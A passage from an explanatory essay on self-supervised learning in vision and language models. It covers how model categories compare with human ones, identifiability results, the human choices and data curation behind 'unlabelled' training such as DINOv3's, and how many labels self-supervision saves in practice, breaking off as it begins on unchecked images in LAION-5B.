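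These correlations probably underestimate what the models encode. The vector for the word "bird" may not lie at the centre of a model's group of birds, and distance from that centre might match typicality better. Writers also tend to mention what is unusual, so they may call a penguin a "flightless bird" more often than they call a robin a bird. The test also measures only distances between vectors, and a model could still give a sensible answer if asked which bird was more typical.

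Shani and colleagues go further and argue that language models compress categories too aggressively and lose nuance as a result. They base this on the score

L = I(X; C) + β · D

where lower values are better. I(X; C) is the number of bits that knowing an item's group C provides about which item X it is. With eight items in two groups of four, it is log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 1 bit. D is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group, and β sets how much that distance counts. The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories for every number of clusters tested.

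This comparison favours the models. K-means works by making D small, while nobody designed human categories to be compact in a language model's vector space. The clusters would probably have scored better even if the model's vectors reflected human similarity judgments perfectly. The results on category boundaries and typicality don't depend on this score, so they are better evidence of how models differ from people.

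### Why the groups differ

A difference in level of detail is the least worrying cause of mismatch, because a probe can merge separate clusters of breeds into "dog" as long as each cluster contains only dogs. Such a difference partly explains the 14-point drop from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-20.

Similar backgrounds or surface appearance can put green lizards in a cluster with leaves, or indoor cats with indoor dogs. Merging clusters can't fix these errors because each cluster already mixes categories that people separate. Retraining on human judgments corrected this for lizards, but if nearly every photograph of a species in the collection has the same background, the data give a model little basis for separating the species from the background.

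Some groups combine things that are found together instead of things of the same kind. Aubret and colleagues found that kites, surfboards and boats formed a small cluster in DINO's backbone, even after the researchers had removed the backgrounds. These are a toy, sports equipment and a vehicle, but all three appear at the seaside. The cages on VGG-16's "animal" dimension might be there because cages and animals appear together, or because fur and wire mesh share a fine texture. People's similarity judgments also reflect shared settings to some extent. Such groups become errors when someone treats them as kinds, for instance by counting everything in the seaside cluster as a boat.

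The most difficult categories depend on facts that a picture doesn't show. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues found that networks represented food and animals well but royal and sports-related objects poorly. A crown looks little like a throne, and a shuttlecock looks little like a canoe. Video can partly reveal function by showing people sitting on stools, benches and armchairs, which gives these objects a shared context. Categories based on law or convention are harder to see. A stolen bicycle, for example, looks like any other bicycle. More images would help a model learn such categories only if something visible happened to occur with them.

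### Can text supply what pictures lack?

Text contains much of this missing information. People write that whales are mammals, that crowns belong to monarchs and that certain species are protected. A language model can learn these statements without category labels. The results from word2vec and GloVe support this, since both methods learned only from text and "furniture" and "clothing" are largely defined by use.

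Text has been less effective at changing how models compare pictures. None of the original vision models did better than DINOv2 on the broad distinctions in Levels, although some had learned from captions. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Google models that process both text and images. Both matched people about as well as the better vision models, or slightly better, but much less well than the models retrained on human judgments. Newer systems may do better.

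A model like Gemini can surely state that a lizard is an animal, so the low scores can't come from missing information about the category. They reflect which similarities the model uses when nobody specifies a purpose. Knowledge from text should help a great deal with a question such as "Which of these are animals?", as long as the model can connect the picture to the right word, which a model trained only on pixels can't do.

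Text also contains several systems of categories. Botanists class the tomato as a fruit, but in 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that it counted as a vegetable under a tariff law. A model can learn both classifications from co-occurrence in text. The right one depends on whether the person asking is studying plants or collecting import duties, which a model can't determine from a photograph of a tomato.

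## How much human guidance remains when the labels are gone?

Unlabelled images alone don't determine which separate properties of the world produced the pixels. A learner needs extra assumptions to identify them, and people supply many of these assumptions when they design the network, choose the training pairs and collect the images.

### One set of pictures, two sets of causes

Researchers call a representation disentangled if each of its numbers follows one underlying factor, such as the size of a dog or the brightness of the light. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data alone can't guarantee such a representation.

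Suppose the photographs in a collection differ only in how large a dog appears and how bright the light is. Measure size s and brightness b from their averages, and assume that the two vary independently, each following the same bell curve. Now define

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2

These new quantities are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Raising u by 1 while v stays fixed raises both size and brightness by 0.71. Either pair, s and b or u and v, can describe every photograph, and both predict the same pictures in the same proportions. A learner that sees only pictures, however many, has no evidence for choosing between the two pairs. If its numbers track u and v, none of them tracks size alone.

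Locatello and colleagues showed that such a mixture exists for any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution. They note in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) that the proof doesn't cover dependent factors, although they expect a similar result there. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), they point out that a particular method may still settle on the true factors in practice, because some solutions suit it better than others.

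The theorem is less of a problem for categories than for individual variables. In the example, going from s and b to u and v is a rotation, which leaves all distances between pictures unchanged, so clusters would stay the same. A linear probe could still read out the dog's size. The theorem becomes a problem when someone wants a single number inside the model to represent size.

### Why the network's design matters

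Contrastive learning has a related gap, and this one does affect categories. Suppose a collection has two photographs of dogs and two of boats, and no crop could have come from more than one photograph. A network gives the two dogs neighbouring vectors and the two boats neighbouring vectors elsewhere. If one dog and one boat swap vectors, each group now has one dog and one boat, but the contrastive loss is unchanged because crops of the same photograph still match and the overall set of vectors is the same.

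These two solutions have the same loss. A real network would probably find the first one, because similar pixels tend to produce similar vectors. Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues argued in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) that theories of contrastive learning have to include such tendencies, known as inductive biases. HaoChen and Ma developed a theory that includes them in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (2022). They showed that a network with limited capacity recovers the clusters that suit its architecture and ignores many others in the data.

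More data doesn't necessarily make up for a lack of variety in the training pairs. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) reports experiments in which the pairs were not varied enough to determine the underlying structure. The contrastive loss then failed to recover that structure, however much data was used, unless the network's design also restricted the possible solutions. People choose that design, usually after seeing which ones work, although a design that favors similar pixels provides far less specific guidance than a label such as "dog".

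### What pairs can recover

Unlike single pictures, pairs of views show which changes leave something the same. With suitable pairs, researchers can prove that a network recovers the underlying factors up to a rotation. Zimmermann and colleagues proved this for InfoNCE in 2021, assuming that the differences within pairs have no preferred direction among the factors, as *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) recounts. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) gives a similar proof for LeJEPA, which pushes vectors towards a Gaussian cloud.

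These results don't contradict Locatello and colleagues, because a rotation can still turn size and brightness into u and v. *DSReg* (2026) makes this point about LeJEPA. To recover individual factors, it also uses information about how the observations depend on each estimated factor.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that image models and language models converge on the same representation of the world as they grow, an idea they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a version of it for networks that match the representations of paired inputs.

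Their theorem starts with a finite set of world states z. Each kind of data m, such as photographs or captions, turns a state into an observation g_m(z), and no two states give the same observation. If a network f_m for each kind of data reaches the best possible value of its training objective, then

f_m(g_m(z)) = Q_m h(z)

Here h is one representation of the world that all the networks share, and Q_m is a rotation or reflection that can differ between them. The result follows because each observation identifies its state. As long as the photograph pairs and the caption pairs relate the same states equally often, training on either is the same problem written in different symbols, so the solutions are the same.

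It must also have only one solution, apart from rotations, as the table of forks, plates, boats and waves shows. For networks whose vectors have zero average and uncorrelated entries of equal variance, the best solution uses the table's leading eigenvectors, leaving out the one that gives every item the same value. The remaining eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With one dimension, an image network and a text network both have to separate the tableware from the sea items. With two dimensions, the two eigenvalues of 0.2 tie for second place. The image network might then learn to tell fork from plate and the text network to tell boat from wave, and no rotation would make the two networks agree.

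Balestriero and LeCun call pairs of separate observations, such as two people's descriptions of one scene, "good views". Two crops of one photograph are "bad views" because they share its viewpoint and lighting. A network can match such crops by storing these details, which no caption network could reproduce.

### How far the text experiments depend on people and CLIP

The first experiments used about 29,000 Flickr photographs, each with five captions written by people. The researchers trained text networks on the captions alone and compared each network with a frozen DINOv2. For every test photograph and its caption, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model's space and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap expected by chance is 0.01. The network trained to match different captions of the same photograph scored 0.232, one trained to match fragments of a single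 caption scored 0.132, and one trained to predict the next word scored 0.122.

All three learned from the same captions, so the difference in their results came from the choice of pairs. But choosing the pairs requires knowing which captions describe the same photograph, and people recorded that when they built the collection. This grouping gives the text network information from the pictures, even though it never receives the pictures themselves.

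The larger experiments used text from 940 million web images. A text network with 109 million parameters scored 0.184 on a different test, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times its size. Each image came with its original web text and two captions generated by LLaVA, an automatic captioner. LLaVA processes images with CLIP, which was trained on captions. In one comparison, Balestriero and LeCun used no captioner and paired the original text with a paraphrase made from that text alone. The score was 0.060, compared with 0.107 with LLaVA's captions.

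The lead over large language models therefore depends heavily on human captions, which reached the text network through CLIP and LLaVA. The evidence that good views beat bad ones is stronger, because the competing networks trained on the same texts. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge both points and say that no experiment meets the theorem's conditions exactly. Captions leave out much of a scene, most of the image networks trained on crops, and the proof that solutions are unique doesn't cover LeJEPA, the method they used.

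Li (2026) raises a further problem in the note *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*. If both observations in every pair show the same state, forks are paired only with forks and plates only with plates. Every eigenvalue is then 1, so nothing favours separating table from sea over any other pattern. With 60 states and vectors of eight numbers, the solutions form a space of 436 dimensions, while rotations of any one solution cover only 28.

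Li accepts that the formal theorem still holds, because it also allows pairs of different but related states. The objection applies to the informal summary that two observations of one scene are enough. Something also has to link one dog scene to another. In the Flickr experiments, that link probably came from shared words in the captions and from the network's design, neither of which the theorem describes.

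### Choices people make before training

Photographers, website owners and researchers all influence what an image model learns, even if none of them labels a picture. *Position* (Lao, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that "unlabelled" therefore doesn't mean free of human supervision. One of the paper's examples is an ordinary web image search, where most tigers appear in the centre and in a standard pose, and many cups have the handle on the right.

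Centring gives a model much less information than a class name does. A label chosen from ImageNet's 1,000 classes provides up to about 10 bits per picture (log₂ 1,000). Centring doesn't identify the animal as a tiger, but it does indicate roughly where the animal is, which makes two random crops likely to show the same object. The photographer's framing therefore partly substitutes for the missing mask.

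Researchers then decide which pictures to keep. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, and each picture is in the collection because people judged that it showed one of those classes. Deleting the labels before training doesn't undo that selection. If the collection has hundreds of pictures of each dog breed and few of mosses, the model has more evidence for telling dog breeds apart than for telling mosses apart.

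People also choose which alterations the model should treat as irrelevant. A mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but mirroring a road sign can turn "left turn only" into "right turn only", so a model trained to ignore mirroring may be unable to tell these signs apart. Lao also gives the examples of microscope images and medical scans, which may not have a main object for two crops to share.

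Lao plots the ImageNet linear-probe accuracy of DINO models against the amount of training data to show how the pictures and the training objective interact. Accuracy rises as researchers add pictures of single, prominent objects, but falls when they add more general scenes. He attributes the fall to crops of the same picture that no longer show the same thing. However, ImageNet itself consists mostly of pictures of prominent objects, so the test favours models trained on similar pictures. The decline therefore doesn't establish that training on general scenes makes a model worse at understanding them.

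Researchers also use labels to choose between training runs. Siméoni and colleagues kept DINOv3's learning rate constant partly so that they could continue training for as long as its scores on labelled benchmarks improved. The labels never adjust the network's weights directly, but they influence which settings and checkpoints researchers keep. Comparisons can also be uneven, as in the text experiments above, where Balestriero and LeCun tuned the settings only for the good-view network.

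### How DINOv3's training images were chosen

Siméoni and colleagues measured what their selection of training images contributed to DINOv3. They started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, which had already passed the platform's content moderation. They built the training data from three parts.

For the first part, they used DINOv2 to give every image a vector and grouped the vectors with k-means at five levels, from 200 million small clusters to 25,000 large ones. They then sampled evenly across this hierarchy so that common subjects, such as selfies, would not displace rare ones. This left 1.689 billion images, about a tenth of the pool. Nobody named the clusters, but DINOv2 determined which images counted as similar, and its developers had selected its training data.

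The second part consists of images from the pool that resemble those in chosen "seed" datasets. Siméoni and colleagues say it is meant to cover visual concepts relevant to later tasks, so people's expectations about how they would use the model determined this part of its training data. The third part consists of public research datasets, including ImageNet.

DINOv3's training gives ImageNet far more weight than its size suggests. Each training step processes 4,096 images, and in a tenth of the steps they all come from the standard ImageNet collection of 1.3 million. Over the first million steps, that is about 410 million draws, so each ImageNet picture is used roughly 320 times, while the other images are used only about twice on average. The training doesn't use ImageNet's labels, but DINOv3's ImageNet score still comes from a model trained heavily on pictures that people chose to represent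 ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

The researchers tested the selection by training the same kind of model for 200,000 steps on different data. ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions and settings, iNaturalist tests how well a model recognizes species, and the Paris test measures how well it finds other pictures of the same landmark.

| Training images | ImageNet, linear probe | ObjectNet | iNaturalist 2021 | Paris landmarks |
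|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Balanced by clustering | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrieved near seed datasets | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Full mixture | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Selection raised ImageNet accuracy by only 2.4 points, but it added 17 points for species and nearly 23 for landmarks. A model can evidently learn broad everyday categories from unselected pictures, but it needs enough examples of unusual things to learn fine distinctions. Clustering alone provided most of the improvement for landmarks and about two thirds of it for species. Much of the benefit therefore came from balancing the data, which requires less knowledge of the later tests than retrieving pictures near seed datasets.

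### What later "unsupervised" methods inherit

Methods that build on a pretrained model also inherit these choices. For example, the clustering method ICCE used no labels in training but started from DINOv2's vectors. TokenCut and VideoCUPS rely on DINO in the same way.

Lao measured how common this is at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. He and his assistants checked by hand all 287 papers from 2020 to 2025 with "unsupervised" in the title. The share that relied on an outside pretrained model rose steadily. A few families of models accounted for much of this, including DINO, CLIP, MoCo and image-generating diffusion models. A method built on CLIP benefits from human captions even if its own training uses none.

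He also used a language model to scan 17,435 CVPR papers. The share that dealt with unsupervised or self-supervised learning rose from 10.1% in 2015 to 22.2% in 2021, then fell to 12.9% in 2025. He suggests that researchers may now treat self-supervised models as standard tools and no longer mention them as a contribution, or that methods with weaker assumptions may compare poorly with those that start from a large pretrained model. He acknowledges that the counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

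His remedy is a short checklist for papers that claim to learn without labels. Researchers would report:

- which pretrained models they used and roughly how much computing these took
- whether they kept those models frozen or trained them further
- the size, type and availability of the pretraining data, and its overlap with the later task
- where the data came from, how they were filtered, and any bias towards particular objects, viewpoints or scenes
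- which alterations the model learned to ignore, and where that is known to fail
- whether anyone tuned the pretraining on the evaluation data

One objection is that every learning system involves human choices, so the distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning is mostly a matter of words. Lao agrees that every system involves such choices but replies that hidden ones make it hard to know why a method works or when it will fail. Others say that researchers should exploit the regularities of web pictures, or that only performance matters. Lao doesn't object to exploiting these regularities, but says strong results may not carry over to data that lacks them. Another concern is that more attention to assumptions would fragment the field. He answers that methods for different settings could then be judged within those settings.

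The replies make a good case for disclosure, but a checklist records only that a choice was made, not how much it contributed. Lao hopes researchers will eventually also measure how strongly a method depends on particular data. One way to do this is to hold the method fixed and change the pictures, as in the DINOv3 comparison.

### Training with less selection

Fan and colleagues (2025) scaled DINOv2's method to seven billion parameters but did not curate the data. According to Siméoni and colleagues, the model did well on tasks that involve the whole image but was disappointing on those that require accurate patch vectors. The missing curation may not be the cause, because DINOv3's patch vectors also deteriorated in long training runs until its developers added Gram anchoring.

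Even a raw collection of web images reflects what people thought worth photographing and posting. Head-mounted cameras remove much of this selection because nobody frames each picture. In the gaze-tracking study described earlier, a ResNet-50 trained on such video from adults classified about half of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, roughly 17 percentage points below SimCLR trained on ImageNet. The training methods also differ, so the gap is only a rough guide to the value of human framing. The result suggests that a network can learn many everyday categories without that framing.

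Video recorded from a child's viewpoint is a more demanding test. The SAYCam videos, filmed by cameras that young children wore on their heads, show scenes that are cluttered, partly hidden and constantly moving. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake as evidence that high-level visual representations can emerge from such input with little built-in structure.

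Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) added the speech of the children's caregivers. Their model, CVCL, uses contrastive learning to match each utterance with a video frame from around the same time. This is weak supervision, since the caregivers were talking to a child, not labelling data. It is also unreliable, because an adult may say "ball" before the ball comes into view.

The test gives the model a word and four pictures to choose from, so guessing scores 25%. It covers 15 categories with 100 trials each. When Silva and colleagues retrained CVCL, it averaged 70.2%. It scored 94% on cars, computers and cribs, but only 29% on baskets, 26% on feet and 23% on hands. Children see hands constantly, so frequency alone evidently doesn't produce a usable link between a word and an object.

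Silva and colleagues suspected that the model was matching words to whole frames when the named object filled only a small part of them. Their model, BabyMind, divides nearby frames into masks, follows each masked object for a short time, and matches the utterance to the best candidate. This raised average accuracy to 72.8%, with hands at 31% and feet at 39%, but accuracy on balls fell from 86% to 75%. The overall gain is 39 more correct answers out of 1,500 from a single training run, so it needs repeating. The masks come from a SAM-style generator, so some of the model's objects came indirectly from human annotators, even though it was meant to learn as a child does.

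## How many labels does self-supervised training save in practice?

Before a backbone trained without labels can be used for a task, someone has to connect its vectors to categories such as tumours or pedestrians and check whether the result is right. People provide labels and judgments for four purposes, and self-supervised training affects each differently.

| Use of human input | Effect of self-supervised training |
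|---|---|
| Training the backbone | Removes the labels, though people still select the data |
| Adapting the backbone to a task | Usually reduces the number of labels, by widely varying amounts |
| Evaluating the result | Leaves the need in place |
| Shaping a language model's behaviour after pretraining | Makes small sets of human examples more effective, but does not replace them |

The large saving in the first row is hypothetical. If naming the main object in a picture took five seconds, labelling the 1.689 billion web images in DINOv3's largest training set would take about 2.3 million hours, which nobody would have paid for. In practice, self-supervised training lets developers use images that would otherwise have gone unused, or that they could have used only with captions.

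The saving in the second row matters most to someone with a particular task. Siméoni and colleagues say that "a few annotations and a linear model" are enough for good predictions about each part of an image. At the extreme, labels are needed only to name groups that already exist. When a forest has no annotated pictures, Deoli and Berns outline regions in 5 to 10 pictures by hand and use them to assign 16 clusters of patches to classes such as sky and trunk.

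### The saving depends on the comparison

*Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) tests how well models recognise critical infrastructure in satellite images. It uses macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many members of a class a model finds with how often it is right when it names that class. Rare and common classes count equally. In its tests, a network trained from random weights scored 0.392 with all the labels and 0.287 with 30% of them. Four pretrained models scored above 0.392 with only 30% of the labels.

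That looks like a saving of at least 70%, but as with VideoCUPS, the fairer baseline is a freely available pretrained network.

In *Does It Depend on the Split?*, Deivasihamani and Puttashamachar (2026) used such a baseline to identify 20 classes of tree and cleared land in aerial photographs. They compared a linear classifier on a frozen DINOv3, pretrained on 493 million satellite images, with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's labels and then fully fine-tuned. The table gives macro F1 in areas that neither model had seen during training for the task.

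| Labelled training patches | Frozen DINOv3 | Retrained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 343 (1%) | 0.329 | 0.320 |
| 3,312 (10%) | 0.506 | 0.506 |
| 33,126 (100%) | 0.640 | 0.648 |

The self-supervised model saved no tree labels at any of these sizes. It didn't need ImageNet's 1.3 million labels, but those already existed. Calculating its features and training the classifier took less than seven minutes, while retraining the ResNet-50 took about an hour. The experiment compares two practical options, but it doesn't isolate the effect of self-supervision because the models also differ in design and pretraining data.

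The result also depended on how the researchers chose the test photographs. In the dataset's official test, the ResNet-50 led DINOv3 by 0.764 to 0.685. But 28.8% of the test patches overlapped a training or validation patch, and copying the label of the nearest such patch was correct for 83.6% of them. The ResNet-50's lead disappeared when the researchers set aside whole two-kilometre squares for testing. On the five rarest classes, DINOv3 scored 0.566 and the ResNet-50 0.445 in this second test, although these classes came from so few places that the difference could be due to chance.

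### Adapting a model with records that already exist

Scientific images often come with metadata, such as the date, place or instrument settings. *Who Needs Labels?* (Gardès, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses this metadata to adapt DINOv3 to a new field. The method, FINO, continues self-supervised training on unlabelled images from that field, using the DINO and iBOT losses and LeJEPA's SIGReg term. It also adds a loss for the metadata, which makes it weakly supervised.

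One of the datasets, the Human Protein Atlas, contains microscope images of cells, and the task is to identify where in the cell a protein is. Laboratories record which antibody they used to make the protein visible. For each of the thousands of antibodies, FINO keeps a prototype, a running average of the teacher's vectors for images made with that antibody. The added loss is InfoNCE with prototypes in place of other images. It pulls together images made with the same antibody, which tend to show the protein in the same part of the cell. FINO can also train the backbone to discard metadata, such as the year of a satellite image, by reversing the error signal before it reaches the backbone.

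On this task, FINO needed far fewer labels than ordinary supervised retraining from the same DINOv3 weights. With 1% of the labels, or about 940 images, FINO had an F1 score of 50.9 out of 100, compared with 29.3 for supervised retraining. With 10%, FINO scored 57.0, more than supervised retraining achieved with all 94,270 labelled images (53.3).

FINO had also trained on the other images without labels, along with their antibody records, so it had more information than the supervised model. But those images and records were already in the collection. The main results, which use all the labels, show where the improvement came from. The satellite score is accuracy on the group of images where a model does worst. The X-ray score, AUROC, is the chance that a model ranks an image with a given finding above one without it.

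| Method | Cells, F1 | Satellite, worst-group accuracy | Wildlife, F1 | Chest X-rays, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv3 | 42.2 | 45.0 | 51.4 | 75.9 |
| Supervised retraining | 52.6 | 40.5 | 43.4 | 80.7 |
| Further self-supervised training | 60.0 | 48.4 | 50.0 | 81.1 |
| FINO | 61.2 | 53.3 | 52.9 | 81.7 |

For cells, most of the gain over supervised retraining came from further self-supervised training, and the antibody records added only 1.2 points. For wildlife photographs, which resemble DINOv3's original data, the frozen model was nearly as good as FINO.

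The metadata helped most with satellite images, but only after people had chosen the right fields. Gardès and colleagues trained the model to represent the region and discard the year, and they used labelled validation images to make such choices. When they trained it to represent all 13 available fields, the score was 48.4, the same as without metadata. Guiding the adaptation with the task's own labels instead gave at most 48.5. FINO can therefore save a great many training labels, but choosing the useful fields still takes some labelled images.

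### When a general model falls short

Ultrasound is a harder test for DINOv3, because grainy ultrasound images look little like web photographs. *UltraBench 2* (Radhachandran, Tupper and colleagues, 2026) compared general and ultrasound-specific models on 21 tasks, with at most 1,000 labelled examples (images, scan sequences or patients) for each. On tasks such as telling benign from malignant tumours, the best DINOv3 model had an average macro F1 of 0.583, while URFM, an ultrasound model, scored 0.645. But a DINOv3 model scored highest at outlining tumours and other abnormal structures.

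This difference is consistent with the distinction between finding an object and naming it. The edge of a tumour is visible in the image, but judging whether the tumour is malignant depends on subtler signs that a general model's training did little to teach it. URFM may also have benefited from text. Its developers trained it to reproduce the representations of BiomedCLIP, which learned from medical images and their captions, and Radhachandran and colleagues suspect that this explains much of its lead.

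Choosing a suitable pretrained model can also save labels. *VoxForge* (2026) presents a model for three-dimensional medical scans. On one collection of CT scans, it matched another model, SPECTRE, using 29 labelled scans to SPECTRE's 293, with both backbones frozen. But on another dataset, AISD, SPECTRE did better when only 5% or 10% of the labels were available, so even among specialised models the saving doesn't transfer reliably between tasks.

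The remaining labels also have to be accurate. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), DINOv3 reached an AUROC of 90.3 with clean labels, compared with 86.4 for a model pretrained on ImageNet. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the labels, DINOv3's performance dropped more than the ImageNet model's, and at 40% noise DINOv3 performed worse. Few projects have labels that bad, but a team that saves money by hiring less careful annotators could lose some of the gain from the better pretrained model.

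### What a street scene costs

*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts et al., 2016) reports that outlining and checking one image took more than 1.5 hours on average. The 2,975 training images therefore took at least 4,460 hours. Labeling a tenth of them would take about 450 hours, saving about 4,000 hours, or $80,000 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour.

We can use UniMatch V2 to estimate how much accuracy that loses. It is a semi-supervised method, so it learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. A slowly updated teacher model predicts the class of each pixel in an unlabelled image. If the teacher is at least 95% confident, its prediction becomes a pseudo-label that the student model is trained to reproduce from a heavily altered version of the image. UniMatch V2 starts from DINOv2, whereas earlier methods of this kind mostly used ResNet backbones.

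The table shows mIoU scores on Cityscapes. UniMatch V2's scores are as listed in *CW-BASS v2* (2026), and the baseline, which used only the labelled images, is from *When Confidence Fails* (2025).

| Labelled images | Outlining time | UniMatch V2 with DINOv2 | Baseline with labelled images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 186 (1/16) | 279 hours | 83.6 | 63.1 |
| 372 (1/8) | 558 hours | 84.3 | 70.5 |
| 744 (1/4) | 1,116 hours | 84.5 | 73.1 |
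| 1,488 (1/2) | 2,232 hours | 85.1 | 76.2 |

A tenth of the training set is 298 images, which falls between the first two rows of the table. With that many labels, UniMatch V2 should score about 1 point lower than with half the labels. The last doubling of the labels added 0.6 points. If going from half the labels to the full set added the same amount, using only a tenth would lower the score by 1.4 to 2.1 points compared with the full set. The baseline's score drops far more, by almost 6 points when the labels are cut from half the set to an eighth.

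The backbone and the unlabelled street scenes both contribute to this saving, and results on another collection, Pascal, help to separate their effects. According to *UniMatch V2* (2024), a ResNet-101 trained on all 1,464 carefully labelled images scored 73.5, while DINOv2 scored 76.9 with only 92 of them. Adding unlabelled images to those 92 raised DINOv2's score to 86.3. Without the unlabelled images, DINOv2 needed between 366 and 732 labels to do as well. Self-supervised pretraining therefore saved more than 90% of the labels relative to the older ResNet-101, and semi-supervised learning cut the number DINOv2 needed to reach 86.3 by a factor of four to eight.

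Rougher labels can save time too. Cordts and colleagues also had people draw coarse outlines, which took less than seven minutes per image. At that rate, all 2,975 training images would take under 350 hours, less time than precise outlines for a tenth of them. The coarse outlines covered only about two thirds of the pixels and missed detail near the edges of objects, but 97% of the pixels they labelled agreed with the precise version.

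### Testing still takes people

Cityscapes has another 2,025 precisely outlined images for validation and testing, which took at least 3,000 hours to label. Self-supervised training doesn't reduce the number of these images needed, because testing on fewer images gives a less certain result however the model was trained. Cutting the training labels by 90% would therefore reduce the total labeling time from 7,500 hours to about 3,500, a saving of just over half.

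Many teams can use the same test once it exists, but a hospital or city whose images differ from the test images may need its own. A general backbone also needs tests for each use. Siméoni and colleagues evaluated DINOv3 on more than 60 benchmarks, most of which rely on human labels or physical measurements.

Labels can also reveal a fault that the training loss does not. In *HERO*, Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 500 million small images of tissue without diagnoses. They checked whether each test image's nearest neighbours showed the same kind of tissue even when they came from different hospitals. On a set of breast cancer images, HERO scored 0.836 out of 1 and an older self-supervised model, Phikon-v2, scored 0.019, so Phikon-v2 grouped the images mostly by hospital. Calculating these scores required human records of which images contained cancer.

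### Teaching a language model how to answer

Language models learn grammar, facts and many concepts from unlabelled text, but predicting the next word doesn't teach them to give helpful answers. The text likely to follow an exam question, for example, might be another question. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank a language model's answers. The researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings and used its scores to adjust the first. People preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had less than a hundredth as many parameters.

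The contractors' data covered tens of thousands of prompts, compared with hundreds of billions of words in pretraining. This small amount was enough because the model had already learned English and chemistry through self-supervised training. But the unlabelled text contains many ways of answering a question, from patient explanation to insult, and the prediction loss doesn't indicate which one the developer wants.

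Developers have since replaced some of this work. In Anthropic's "constitutional" method, also from 2022, a model replaces people in judging whether answers are harmful, using written principles, but the method still uses human judgments about helpfulness. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer. People then write principles, problems and tests instead of ranking every answer, so each hour of their work affects more training examples.

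### Why demand for human data can grow

The market for this work was large in 2025. In June, Meta agreed to invest about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, a data-labelling company, two months before Meta released DINOv3. Reuters reported in July that Surge AI, a competitor of Scale, had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024. Mercor recruits professionals such as doctors and lawyers to write and grade training tasks. It said in October that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, which is more than 18 times the $80,000 saved on Cityscapes.

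These figures show that self-supervised pretraining hasn't made human data a minor expense, but they measure different things, and none is a total for spending on labels. Meta's investment, for example, also brought Scale's chief executive to Meta, and a company's revenue may include software and other services.

Lowering the cost of each task can increase the total demand for labels, because more tasks become worth doing. Suppose a company needs 3,000 labelled images to train a system for one task and 2,000 to test it. If a better backbone cuts the training images to 300, the total for the task falls from 5,000 to 2,300. But if the company can now afford to build systems for 20 tasks, it needs 46,000 labelled images, 40,000 of them for testing.

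The remaining labeling also costs more per item. Almost anyone can outline a car, but judging whether a language model's legal argument or treatment plan is sound requires a professional and may take several hours. As models improve, they get the easier examples right, so developers have to pay for labels on harder ones.

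## What checks on data are lost when nobody labels it?

An annotator who spends an hour and a half outlining a street scene also inspects it. If the file is corrupted or the picture shows something illegal, the annotator can reject it and report it. Self-supervised training removes this check along with the labels. Nobody has looked at most of the pictures in a collection of a billion, and the training loss treats a corrupted file like any other picture.

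### Annotators make mistakes too

Labelling is an imperfect check, even in the datasets researchers use for testing. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in 10 popular test sets of images, text and audio. They had a trained model predict the labels and flagged the examples whose given labels conflicted most strongly with its predictions. Five online workers then checked each flagged example, or each one in a random sample for the two largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

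On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and the true rate could be higher because nobody rechecked the examples that the model didn't flag. Among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the workers rejected 2,916 labels, or 5.8%. For 1,428 of these, most workers preferred the model's suggestion. Another 597 images matched both labels, 293 matched neither, and the workers reached no majority on the rest. Correcting the errors didn't change the ranking of the models that Northcutt and colleagues tested. Still, the one-point gap between DINOv3 and the Perception Encoder on ImageNet means little when workers rejected 5.8% of the labels.

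Annotators also answer only the question they are given. The full ImageNet collection took its category names from WordNet, including slurs and other insults for people, and workers checked only whether photographs matched the names. The researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew public attention to these categories in 2019. The ImageNet team reviewed 2,832 categories of people, judged 1,593 of them unsafe, and set out to remove about 600,000 images. A network trained on the same photographs without labels would never see the insults, so self-supervised training avoids this particular harm.

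### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is an index of more than five billion links to captioned web images. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Nobody had looked through the pictures, so a collection without captions could also go unchecked.

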